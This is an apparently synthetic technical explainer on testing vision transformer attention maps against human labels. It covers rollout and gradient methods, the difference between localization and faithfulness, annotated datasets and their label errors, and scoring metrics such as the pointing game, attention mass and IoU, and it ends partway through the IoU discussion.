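# Testing attention maps in vision models against labelled images

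## What an attention map shows and what labels can check

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them together. It computes attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each patch contributes to the next stage of the computation. An attention map shows those weights over the image, and people usually read its bright areas as the places where the model "looks". Researchers test that reading on images in which human annotators have marked the objects, either with a bounding box (a rectangle drawn round the object) or with a mask, which labels every pixel as inside or outside the object. If the bright areas match the marked region, they at least show where the object is. It is harder to tell whether the match is also evidence about how the model reached its answer.

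Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* and printed attention maps beside the photographs they came from. Based on these maps, they wrote that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification". This statement combines a claim about where the attention weights fall with a claim about what the classification depends on. Comparing a map with an outline of the object can check only where the weights fall.

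### From patches to attention weights

A colour photograph of a boat on a lake, 224 by 224 pixels, divides into N = HW/P² = 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in a grid of 14 by 14. The network lists the pixel values of each patch and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which gives a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in ViT-Base, the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe). It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a token, the unit that all later layers process.

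A CLS token (short for "class"), which corresponds to no part of the image, goes in front of the other 196 tokens. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes its role as gathering information from the entire sequence. A standard classifier computes its answer, such as "boat", from the final state of this token alone, so people who want to explain the answer tend to start from the token's attention weights.

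ViT-Base passes the 197 tokens through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and then a small network that works on every token separately. For the attention step the layer derives three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Stacking all the queries into a matrix Q and all the keys into a matrix K gives every weight at once:

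A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here d is the length of a query vector (64 in ViT-Base), and the softmax function turns each row of matches into positive numbers that add up to one. A has 197 rows and 197 columns, and row i lists the weights that token i gives to every token, including itself. The layer uses these weights to sum the value vectors, applies one more linear step, and adds the result to token i's existing vector. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the token's old content forward even if its attention weight is on other tokens.

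Each layer runs the calculation several times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own queries, keys and values. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one photograph produces 144 matrices, none of which is by definition *the* attention map.

Drawing a map from a chosen matrix means taking the CLS token's row of 197 weights, deleting the weight it gives to itself, putting the other 196 back into their 14 by 14 grid, and enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, give the general rule that, for a square image, a sequence of s tokens yields a grid with √(s−1) patches on each side. They enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which produces smooth contours by blending neighbouring values. The model supplied only one number for every 256 pixels. A distant boat ten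 pixels wide can raise the weights of one or two patches at best, and those patches contain mostly water. The maps that Caron and colleagues show look much sharper partly because they were made with 8-pixel patches and larger images, which gave each map 3,600 weights.

Some newer designs have no such row to draw. Swin and MaxViT, for example, restrict attention to windows or sparse grids of patches. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven transformer variants but could compute attention rollout, one of the standard maps, on only one, because the others lacked a CLS token with attention over the whole image.

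### Raw attention, rollout and gradient weighting

The simplest map is raw attention, the CLS row of a single layer (usually the last), taken from one head or averaged over all heads. Averaging merges the heads into one map, which can hide differences between them. Caron and colleagues coloured the last-layer heads of one model separately and found that different heads highlighted different objects or parts of objects, including a small flag.

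A more serious problem with raw attention is that by the last layer, after eleven layers of exchange between tokens, a token no longer represents just its own patch. The token at the boat's position may hold a good deal of information about the water, so a large weight on that token does not establish that the CLS token is receiving information from the boat's pixels. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) raised this problem for text models and proposed attention rollout as a remedy. Rollout averages A over the heads of each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices, 0.5A + 0.5I, across all layers. The CLS row of the product is the map. Chefer and colleagues write each matrix as I + A, which differs only by a constant factor and gives the same picture.

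*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) presents the product as a sum over paths, in which the weights along each route from an input token to the CLS token are multiplied and the results for all routes are added. Suppose an image has only two patches, boat and water, and the network has only two layers. In the second layer, the CLS token puts 0.9 of its attention on the boat token and 0.1 on the water token, so raw attention highlights the boat. In the first layer, the boat token puts 0.8 of its attention on the water token and 0.2 on itself, the water token attends only to itself, and the CLS token puts 0.4 on each patch and 0.2 on itself. After each layer's attention matrix is averaged with the identity matrix, the routes from the water patch carry 0.5 × 0.2 through the CLS token, 0.45 × 0.4 through the boat token and 0.05 × 1 through the water token,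 for a total of 0.33. The routes from the boat patch carry 0.37, so the two patches contribute nearly equally despite the nine-to-one preference for the boat in raw attention.

Some evidence suggests that the correction helps. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, blanked out the input words one at a time, and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with that ranking was 0.29 for last-layer raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But the model was small and the task was narrow. On a larger model for judging sentiment, where they compared the maps with input gradients instead, the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither map was much use.

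Rollout also treats attention as if it combined linearly from layer to layer, leaves out the value vectors, and, as Chefer and colleagues object, cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method weights the attention by its effect on one chosen class. For the class "boat", they compute the gradient of the boat score with respect to every attention weight (how much the score would change if the weight rose slightly). They multiply each gradient by a relevance value, found by dividing the output score among the parts of the network, layer by layer, back towards the input. They keep the positive products, average them over the heads, add the identity matrix I, and multiply across layers as in rollout. Other methods use the gradient without the relevance value.

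Only the gradient-weighted maps are calculated for a particular class. Raw attention and rollout are class-agnostic, which means they give the same map whichever class one asks about. If a dog stands on the boat's deck, the map for "boat" is also the map for "dog". A good match with the boat's mask is therefore not evidence that the map explains the answer "boat" in particular. Using a gradient or relevance does not guarantee different maps for different classes. Chefer and colleagues found that several variants of relevance propagation gave practically the same map for different classes.

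Class-specificity also complicates comparisons between methods. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps from a breast MRI classifier by removing patches, brightest first, and recording how fast the model's confidence fell. A lower score means a faster fall. Gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.336 when it used the class. When its maps were averaged over all classes, the score rose to 0.409, about the same as the 0.407 for plain last-layer attention. On this one task, the gradient's advantage came largely from making the maps class-specific.

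### A boat that the classifier recognised by the water

People use heatmaps to support three different claims, and an old example shows how they differ. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with bounding boxes for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools local features such as texture over the whole image. They did about equally well on the class "boat", with average precision of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier. But in the relevance maps, the network's relevance lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the water below it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) reports that this held for almost every sample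 in the dataset. Such a classifier will do well on a test set full of boats afloat, but *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it will fail on a boat sitting on a trailer.

Neither classifier was a transformer, and the maps were not attention maps, but a vision transformer could learn the same shortcut. A hypothetical example is an attention map for the answer "boat" from a transformer that has learned it.

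Localization is the claim that the map lies on the boat. Checking it requires only the map and the annotator's mask, and any number that measures their agreement is a localization score. Faithfulness is the degree to which the map marks the regions that affect the model's output. Measuring it requires intervening on the model or the image, which a mask can't replace. A perturbation test, for instance, hides or restores regions in the order the map ranks them. The remaining claim, that the model relies on the boat and not on its surroundings, is about the model alone, and its truth doesn't depend on any map.

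With the boat and the water as the only candidates, there are four possible cases:

| Bright area of the map | What the "boat" score depends on | Agreement with the boat's mask | Is the map faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | Boat | High | Yes |
| Boat | Water | High | No |
| Water | Water | Low | Yes |
| Water | Boat | Low | No |

If the attention map stays on the boat, a model that uses the boat and a model that uses the water get the same localization score. This can easily happen with attention. Caron and colleagues trained their network without any labels, and its last-layer maps still traced the outlines of objects. At that stage the network has no "boat" output, so the outline cannot be the reason for one. If we then freeze the network and train two simple classifiers on top of it, one may use features of the water and the other features of the boat. Both will have the same attention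 map, because the map depends only on the frozen network.

Medical imaging provides a real example of similar-looking maps that score differently when tested. Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant case in which every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. Over the whole test set, however, the removal scores of those methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for removing patches at random. The model was weak, with an accuracy of 0.57 over three classes, and the agreement with the lesion was judged by eye from a single case. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of inferring that a map is faithful because it highlights the right place. The same paper notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion simply because of image structure or preprocessing.

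A low localization score is also hard to interpret. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model is using the water. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes localization the wrong test of an explanation, because it compares the map with the image and its label but leaves out the model. They warn that ranking methods by localization invites confirmation bias, since the winner is whichever method best matches what people expected the model to use. Annotators can't supply the true explanation of a model's output, because in general nobody knows it.

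That objection is right about localization scores used alone, but labels are still useful alongside other evidence. Bach and colleagues first tested their relevance maps for the Fisher vector classifier by disturbing image regions with noise. The classifier's score fell faster when they disturbed regions in the order the map ranked them than in random order. They then used bounding boxes to compare the average relevance outside the box with the average inside. Because they had separate evidence that the maps were at least partly faithful, they could interpret relevance outside the box as the classifier's use of context, and "boat" was among the classes where it relied on context most. Conversely, if the images are constructed so that we know what the model must be using, a mismatch between the map and the label counts against the map.

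Even when a model relies on an object, a faithful map may not fill the object's mask. Chefer and colleagues note that the field has never agreed whether a heatmap should cover all the pixels of an object or only the sparse locations that decide the label. In the neural network that Bach and colleagues examined, much of the relevance for the class "sheep" lay along the animal's contour and none on the wool. Wool makes up most of a sheep's mask, so a faithful map of this network would miss most of the labelled area.

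## Choosing the images: datasets and the labels they carry

The annotators' labels determine which parts of a map count as misses. For example, the network that recognised sheep by their contours places relevance close to the animal's edge. Nearly all of that relevance would fall inside a bounding box, some would spill over the border of a mask, and separate masks for head, body and tail would split it up. The same map would therefore get a different score with each type of label, so a researcher has to find images whose labels fit the question before deciding how to calculate a score.

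### What each kind of label can settle

The cheapest label is a class for the whole image, such as "duck". It tells a researcher which class to compute a gradient-weighted map for, and whether the model got the image right. It contains nothing about location, and Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, show that in some cases even unlimited class labels would not reveal it. Suppose we could score every kind of patch by the exact probability that an image containing it is a duck picture. A threshold on that score separates duck from background only if every kind of duck patch scores at least as high as every kind of background patch. For the duck's feet and the water around them, the condition is

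α = p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) ≥ 1

Photographs of ducks contain far more water than feet. Suppose that 60% of the patches showing webbed feet come from duck pictures (geese have them too), as do 70% of the patches showing water. With these invented figures, α is the ratio of the two, 0.86, and any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Adding pictures of empty lakes would raise α, but someone would still have to mark the duck to check whether the thresholded map fits it.

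The simplest mark an annotator can make on an image is a point. The annotator clicks on one spot, or on several named spots, called keypoints, such as a bird's beak and tail. Researchers can then check whether the brightest patch in the attention map lies nearer the beak or the tail. Because a point has no area, they must decide how close the patch has to be to count as a match. The beak of a distant bird may also share its 16-pixel patch with a good deal of sky.

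A bounding box shows how far an object extends, but it also counts the background inside the box as part of the object. A triangular sailing boat, for example, fills exactly half of the tightest box around it. An attention map could put all its weight on the sky in the box's two upper corners, entirely inside the labelled region, and none on the boat. Boxes are good enough for telling which of several well-separated objects a map lies on, but they are a poor test of whether it lies on a boat or on the water at the hull. The two classifiers that Bach and colleagues compared differed in this way.

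A mask shows whether attention falls on the boat or the water, to within about a patch. Masks come in three forms, which allow different tests. A binary mask separates foreground from background. A semantic mask gives each pixel a class, so two dogs of the same breed merge into one region. An instance mask outlines each dog separately. Testing whether the maps for "dog" and "boat" differ when both are in the picture requires semantic or instance masks, because a binary mask may cover only one of them or combine them into a single foreground.

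Part masks label the parts of an object separately, so they can show whether attention falls on a bird's wing or its head, whereas an object mask gives full credit to attention anywhere on the bird. Part masks are also the fairest labels for a faithful map that covers only the part of an object that decided the model's prediction.

Records of human gaze, or of mouse movements used in place of gaze, show where people look. They describe the viewers as well as the image, unlike the other labels, but they don't show what the model uses.

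### The main photographic datasets

Many vision transformers learn to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, points out that testing such a model on ImageNet images needs no further training.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organisers collected images by querying several search engines for each class, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each image contained the class. For the bounding boxes, one worker drew a single box, a second checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every instance of the class had one. In an evaluation of 200 images from each of ten categories, 97.9% of the images had all their boxes and 99.2% of the boxes were tight. But the workers boxed only one class per image, so a dog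 beside a mailbox has no box if the image's class is "mailbox".

The traditional choice for masks is ImageNet-Segmentation, which the replication study credits to Guillaumin and colleagues (2014). Crowd workers outlined the main object in ten random images from each of 446 classes, and a manual clean-up left 4,276 images in 445 categories. The set has 6,225 binary masks because more than one annotator outlined some of the images. Researchers use it to score explanation maps as if they were rough segmentations, often alongside PASCAL VOC. *Semantic Segmentation In-the-Wild Without Seeing Any Segmentation Examples* (2021) also uses both datasets.

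ImageNet-S is newer and more than eleven times as large. Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, dropped ImageNet classes that have no clear outline, such as "bookshop" and "valley", and kept 919 categories. A team of 15 annotators and four inspectors enlarged the smaller photographs to 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and drew polygons with 400 to 500 points per image. They labelled pixels too hard to assign as "ignore", which excludes them from scoring, and everything outside the 919 categories as "other". When four people annotated the same 100 images, their masks agreed with a mean IoU of 98.7%, falling to 93.4% for objects that cover less than a twentieth of the picture. Disagreement of that size hardly matters for maps with one number per 16-pixel patch. The repository, *The ImageNet-S dataset and toolbox*, keeps the test masks on an evaluation server,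 so anyone computing a new score locally has to use the 12,419 validation images.

PASCAL VOC 2012 comes from an older series of recognition contests. According to the survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020), it has annotations for five tasks, from classification to the layout of people's bodies. Its segmentation part has masks for 20 everyday classes, and *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), among other works, scores attention maps on its 1,449 validation images. COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes annotated by crowd workers, has instance masks for 80 classes. *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (2022) reports an average of 7.3 objects per image in COCO and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. A class-agnostic map cannot single out each of seven objects in turn, and testing on COCO can reveal this weakness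 when single-object images would not.

Both datasets pose a problem for ImageNet classifiers because their classes don't match ImageNet's. PASCAL VOC has one class "dog" where ImageNet has 120 breeds. This doesn't affect raw attention maps, which are computed without choosing a class. For a gradient-weighted map, the researcher has to retrain the classifier's output layer or decide how to combine 120 maps into one, and the score then depends partly on that decision.

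CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, usually with one bird per image. It includes masks, as well as keypoints for body parts such as the beak. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) has part masks for 158 ImageNet classes, 118 of them animals or other things that bend. Classes of the same general kind share one list of parts, which for birds is head, body, wing, foot and tail. The masks can therefore separate the head from the wing but not the beak from the eye. Annotators removed all images with more than one suitable object, and those in which occlusion or an awkward viewpoint left no proper parts to mark. The remaining images are cleaner than ImageNet as a whole, so scores on them may be too optimistic for ordinary photographs. He and colleagues also admit that no rule can fix exactly where a head ends and a body begins.

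Researchers sometimes use PartImageNet, a dataset with part labels, to study whole objects. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared the attention of six differently trained vision transformers with PartImageNet masks to see how well it picked out the foreground, and used the part labels in a separate analysis of the models' internal features. PASCAL-Part also has part labels, for about 10,000 images in PASCAL VOC's 20 classes. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) describes a successor to PartImageNet and compares it with several other datasets, including PACO and ADE20K.

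The last common choice is a 100-class subset of OpenImages, which Choe and colleagues assembled because they worried that methods had become too adapted to ImageNet and CUB. They discarded images with several class labels, balanced the classes and converted the instance masks to binary ones. They also split each of their three datasets into a training set, a small labelled set for tuning and a test set, so that researchers can tune thresholds without using the test images.

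| Dataset | Images with location labels | Labels | Labelled objects in one image | Usual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet boxes | 50,000 validation, 523,966 training | Boxes | All instances of one class | Rough localization across 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 4,276 | Binary masks | One foreground region | Scoring explanation maps as segmentations |
| ImageNet-S | 12,419 validation, 27,423 test, 9,190 training | Semantic masks, 919 categories | One category in most images, more in 8.6% of validation and test images | Segmentation by models that learned without masks |
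| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 1,449 validation | Semantic masks, 20 classes | 2.3 on average | Object outlines from attention maps |
| COCO | 5,000 validation, 118,287 training | Instance masks, 80 classes | 7.3 on average | Crowded scenes and separate objects |
| CUB-200-2011 | 5,994 training, 5,794 test | Boxes, masks, part keypoints | One bird | Localization within closely related classes |
| PartImageNet | 24,095 | Part masks, 158 classes | The parts of one object | Foreground and part tests |
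| OpenImages subset | 2,500 tuning, 5,000 test | Binary masks, 100 classes | One class | Localization with separate tuning images |

### Wrong labels and missing objects

The ImageNet challenge's organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and put the error rate at about 12%. These errors comprise 4,150 images whose original class is not among the new labels and 1,886 that show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

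The two checks covered different images, but much of the gap probably comes from what the annotators were asked to do. The original crowd workers saw candidate images for one class and confirmed that they fitted its definition. Volkov and colleagues' annotators studied related classes together, revised some definitions and looked for everything in the picture that belonged to any class. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder. A non-expert would have had no reason to object to the label, and the error came to light through a reverse image search that led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

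An error like that does limited harm to a test of raw attention, because the box is still around the snake even if the label is wrong. It does more harm to a test of a gradient-weighted map for "Saharan horned viper", because the map is then checked for evidence of a species that isn't in the image.

Objects missing from the labels are a bigger problem for attention maps. Volkov and colleagues found objects or labels from more than one class in 33.3% of the images. In one, the original label is "computer mouse", and the new ones include a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If the attention falls on the keyboard, a test that uses the original label counts this as attention to background, even though the map may accurately show where the weights lie. An image's label usually came from the search query that retrieved it, and the labelled object is often not the most prominent one. Class-agnostic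 maps are affected most, because they can't be computed for the mouse in particular.

The measured share of such images depends on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier estimates between 11.0% and 21.6%, and attribute their higher figure to initially telling annotators to label everything. They later restricted the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because annotators who zoomed in kept finding socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide. One of the earlier estimates, 14.9%, comes from ImageNet ReaL. Its annotators skipped 25,111 validation images because six models all agreed with the original label (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026, *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*). Those images could still contain a second object, even if the models were right about the main one.

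ImageNet-S misses fewer objects than the original ImageNet labels, but it may still be incomplete. Gao and colleagues started from an earlier relabelling, corrected 296 mislabelled images and found 942 more with missing labels. Only 8.6% of their validation and test images have more than one category, far below the share Volkov and colleagues report. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Gao and colleagues left out 81 classes and Volkov and colleagues sometimes give one object two labels. Still, the gap is wide enough to suspect that some objects from the 919 categories are labelled "other", so attention to them counts against the map.

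OpenImages has the same fault at the level of instances. Choe and colleagues found that its masks were good but that many objects had none. A picture of three birds might have masks for only two, so a map that correctly marks all three would lose points for the third. They added "ignore" regions to their subset so that the pixels of unmasked objects don't affect the map's score.

Volkov and colleagues' relabelling produced 96,051 new boxes, which can help avoid some of these problems. For 28,685 validation images, the new annotators found only the original class. Testing on those images alone avoids most disputes about which object the map should highlight, but it leaves out the cluttered pictures. The new boxes are not interchangeable with the old ones because they take in more background. Annotators left a moderate margin round each object, where the 2014 rules required the tightest possible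 fit, and drew a single box round any group of five or more. The same map would therefore tend to have more of its attention inside the new boxes. A detector also suggested boxes that annotators could accept, edit or reject, which may have influenced what they drew. The verification round is still under way.

### Masks drawn by another model

Drawing masks by hand is slow, so some datasets use a model to draw them. *Segmented ImageNet-1K Subset* (ViT-Prisma Contributors, 2024) contains 12,000 ImageNet images for use with a software library for studying vision transformers. Grounded Segment Anything, a system that detects, names and outlines objects, produced all the labels.

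The example on the dataset's page is a photograph of a vulture with four labels: "bird", "dirt field", "vulture" and "land". The boxes for "bird" and "vulture" are almost identical, so one animal counts twice. "Dirt field" and "land" share a box that covers practically the whole picture, so any map would pass if a researcher accepted attention inside any labelled box. The labels are also free text, so someone has to match them to ImageNet's classes before testing a class-specific map. The code supplied with the images assigns a label to a patch if even one of its pixels lies in the mask. This enlarges every object by up to a patch's width on each side, which makes attention considerably more likely to fall inside small objects.

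Machine-made masks are less risky when they aren't used to compute the final score. Choe and colleagues collected 1,000 extra bird photographs to tune methods for CUB. They drew the boxes by hand but generated the masks with Cascade Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network trained on COCO. To check the quality of such masks, they ran the network on the CUB test images and compared its output with the human masks. It scored 89.0 out of 100 on pixel average precision, which measures agreement between a map and a mask, and they judged the quality close to human work. Errors in the extra masks could lead someone to pick a slightly worse threshold, but the reported results are still measured against human labels.

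Chen and colleagues went furthest, giving labels and masks to the entire ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images. Their method computes features for every patch with a vision transformer trained without labels, groups patches with similar features into an object, removes that object and repeats the search. A small classifier then names each region. An earlier project, *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), used a strong classifier to label regions directly, but a whole-image classifier tends to give the main label to every region. In one photograph that Chen and colleagues show, the earlier classifier labelled four boxes "Chesapeake Bay retriever", while theirs labelled three of those boxes as a duck, a minivan and a cart.

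About a fifth of the training images received two or more labels. In the supplement to *Unlocking ImageNet’s Multi-Object Nature*, a doctoral student checked a sample of 50 validation images for which the automatic labels exactly matched the human-verified ones. The masks fitted the objects in 94% of these images, and in the rest they were noisy or covered only part of the object. This is a rough estimate because one person checked only 50 images, all from the easiest group, where the labels already agreed. The released file, *MultiLabel ImageNet-1K Train Annotations with Selected Masks*, lists a confidence for every label, which allows stricter filtering. For example, one photograph of a tench has a second label at 0.501, just above the 0.5 cut-off that Chen and colleagues use in their counts.

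These masks have a more specific problem when used to test attention maps. All four of the settings that produced them group patches by the key or value vectors of an attention layer, and the networks are three generations of DINO, the method that Caron and colleagues introduced. The keys help determine the attention weights, so scoring DINO's attention maps against these masks would partly compare the network with itself, and a mistake common to map and mask would count as a success. Even an unrelated transformer might make some of the same mistakes as DINO, such as merging an animal with its shadow. The masks also cover training images, so a classifier might be tested on pictures it has already seen. They are useful for studying many images without outlining objects by hand, but a claim that attention finds objects needs outlines drawn by people.

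### Gaze and mouse movements as the reference

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) compared explanation maps for vision transformers with records of where people look. They argue that an explanation should be plausible to people as well as faithful to the model, and they measured the two separately.

The first reference Ayyar and colleagues used was MexCulture, a set of 20,000 photographs of Mexican buildings in four classes, such as colonial and prehispanic. Gaze maps exist for 284 of the photographs, recorded while viewers tried to identify the architectural style. This task was similar to the classifier's, which makes the maps a better reference than maps from free viewing would be. The second reference was SALICON, which has 20,000 images of busier scenes. Its maps record mouse pointing, on the assumption that people point where they would look. Ayyar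 and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 of these images.

They tested seven kinds of map, including two of their own. Like rollout, the Rollout Feature Explanation Method (RFEM) multiplies attention across the layers, but it does this for each head separately. It then keeps only the weights well above each head's average and adds the heads together. A class-specific version first multiplies the attention by its gradient.

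On MexCulture, the correlation between map and gaze was highest for the class-specific version of RFEM, at 0.489, compared with 0.450 for plain RFEM and 0.410 for rollout. The standard deviations across images were about 0.17, so the differences between methods are modest.

In the comparison with AttnLRP, a recent method that propagates relevance back from the output, choosing a method by gaze and choosing it by the effect on the model's output lead to opposite decisions. One of the gaze scores measures how well a map separates the places people looked at from the rest of the image, where 0.5 is chance. On MexCulture, plain RFEM scored 0.773, rollout 0.702 and AttnLRP only 0.615. But in a perturbation test on the same dataset, which removes pixels from most to least important and then in the reverse order, AttnLRP did better than plain RFEM, by 0.90 to 0.64. The results again varied widely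 across images, so this doesn't prove that AttnLRP is more faithful.

On SALICON, AttnLRP's correlation with the mouse maps was 0.673, almost the same as the best method's 0.676, but its score for picking out the places people pointed at was 0.494, no better than chance. Ayyar and colleagues suggest that the second score is harder to do well on when images contain several objects. Whatever the reason, agreement with human attention that depends so much on the measure is weak support for any claim about the model.

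### From the question to the dataset

The table lists common questions about attention maps and the datasets best suited to answering them. Where two datasets would do, we favoured masks drawn by people and classes the model was trained on.

| Question | Images | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the map lie on the object, or on the background right beside it? | ImageNet-S validation images | Use ImageNet-Segmentation as well if the score has to be comparable with older results |
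| Does the map find the object at all, across 1,000 classes? | ImageNet boxes | Restrict the test to the 28,685 images on whose single class Volkov and colleagues agree with the original label |
| Does the map change when one asks about a different class? | COCO, or PASCAL VOC images with two or more classes | Settle how the model's classes correspond to the dataset's before looking at any maps |
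| Does attention fall on a bird's head or its wing? | PartImageNet | Treat patches on the boundary between parts as undecided |
| Does it fall on the beak? | CUB keypoints | Fix the permitted distance in advance, and use small patches or large images |
| Which of several methods localizes best once each has its best threshold? | CUB or the OpenImages subset | Tune on the separate images that Choe and colleagues provide |
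| Do people look at the same places? | MexCulture or SALICON | Report a perturbation test next to the gaze score |

Tests of whether a vision-language model attends to "the cup on the left" use referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object in a scene. Medical tests use collections such as chest X-rays with marked findings. To find out whether a model relied on the labelled object, researchers need altered photographs, or synthetic scenes and image grids in which they know the right region beforehand.

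## Turning a map and a label into a score

Reducing an attention map and a label to a single number discards most of the information in both. Published metrics discard different parts, so the same map can fail one test and do well on another. The 16-cell map below shows this. Each cell contains a percentage of the total attention.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
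| Row 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 4 | **18** | **12** | 4 |
| Row 3 | 4 | **10** | *8* | 2 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The object's mask is the three cells in bold. Its bounding box also includes the cell in italics, which is background. The brightest cell is in the top right corner, outside both.

### The brightest point

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare maps from convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers before vision transformers. For each class present in an image, they computed a map, found its highest point and counted a hit if that point lay on any labelled object of the class. Each class then has an accuracy,

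accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the mean over all classes. In the example, the highest point is the corner cell, so the result is a miss, even though the next three cells in order of brightness are exactly the object's.

Only the position of the peak counts. Moving three percentage points of attention from the corner to the other background cells would turn the miss into a hit, with no change on the object. In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) object that the game therefore doesn't measure how precise a map is. But Zhang and colleagues saw advantages in its simplicity. It needs very little processing of the map, which makes it easier to compare different kinds of map fairly. It also doesn't require a map to cover the whole object, so if a network recognises birds by their heads, a faithful map can still get a perfect score.

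Large objects are hard to miss, so Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a difficult subset of images, in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. They also added a 15-pixel tolerance around every labelled region, because some of the maps they compared were only seven cells across.

Small details of the procedure can change the results. In the supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) attributed small differences between their scores and the published ones to resizing all images to 224 by 224 pixels. Their method also caps the values in a map at 1, so several points can tie for the maximum, and they averaged the result over those points.

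Other versions of the game use more of the map. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, counted every point above a threshold as a hit if it was inside the bounding box and a miss if it was outside. They set the threshold so that the points above it hold a chosen share of the map's total. With a share of 60%, the example keeps the cells worth 20, 18, 12 and 10. Three of the four are in the box, so the accuracy is 75%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a stricter rule that counts a hit only if the whole kept area is in the box, which makes the example a miss again.

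If an image has several targets, a single peak can't mark them all. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) presents a game for this case. The game divides the map into 49 squares and checks them from brightest to dimmest until every target has at least one hit.

### The share of attention inside the label

Attention mass in region is the fraction of a map's total weight that falls inside the labelled region R. If aᵢ is the weight at pixel i, then

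mass in R = (sum of aᵢ over the pixels in R) / (sum of aᵢ over all pixels)

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this measure with bounding boxes and called it the energy-based pointing game. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used it with masks and called it relevance mass accuracy. The grid pointing game applies the same idea to mosaics of several images. In the example, the mass is 18 + 12 + 10 + 8 = 48% for the box and 40% for the mask. The extra 8% comes from the background cell in the box's corner.

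A map scores well if little of its weight is on the background, however the rest is spread within the object. A map with all its attention on a bird's eye scores 100%, as does one with its attention spread evenly over the bird. This suits a model that needs only part of an object, but a high score doesn't show that the map follows the object's outline.

The score also depends heavily on the object's size, since a large object contains much of the attention wherever the model puts it. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore excluded images in which the object filled more than half the picture. They also kept only images with a single box for the target class, and noted that masks would have been more accurate than boxes.

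A map can peak inside the labelled box even when most of its weight lies outside it. *G-CAME* (2023) compares two explanation methods for object detectors, G-CAME and D-RISE. In the pointing game, which checks only the peak, G-CAME scored 98% and D-RISE 86%. The gap in weight was much larger, with more than 65% of G-CAME's weight inside the box compared with only 18.4% of D-RISE's.

The formula makes sense only if no weight is negative. Attention weights are never negative, but gradients can be, and a gradient map may also have separate values for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour values into one positive number per pixel and reported each method's best score. This treats the methods alike, but it makes them all look somewhat better than if the choice had been made without the labels.

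### Turning the map into an outline

The most common way to test whether a map covers the object is to choose a threshold, keep the pixels above it, and compare the kept area S with the mask M. IoU, or intersection over union, is

IoU = |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

where the bars denote the number of pixels. It falls when S leaves out part of the object and when S includes background. Arras and colleagues object that IoU therefore penalises faithful maps of classifiers that use only part of an object.

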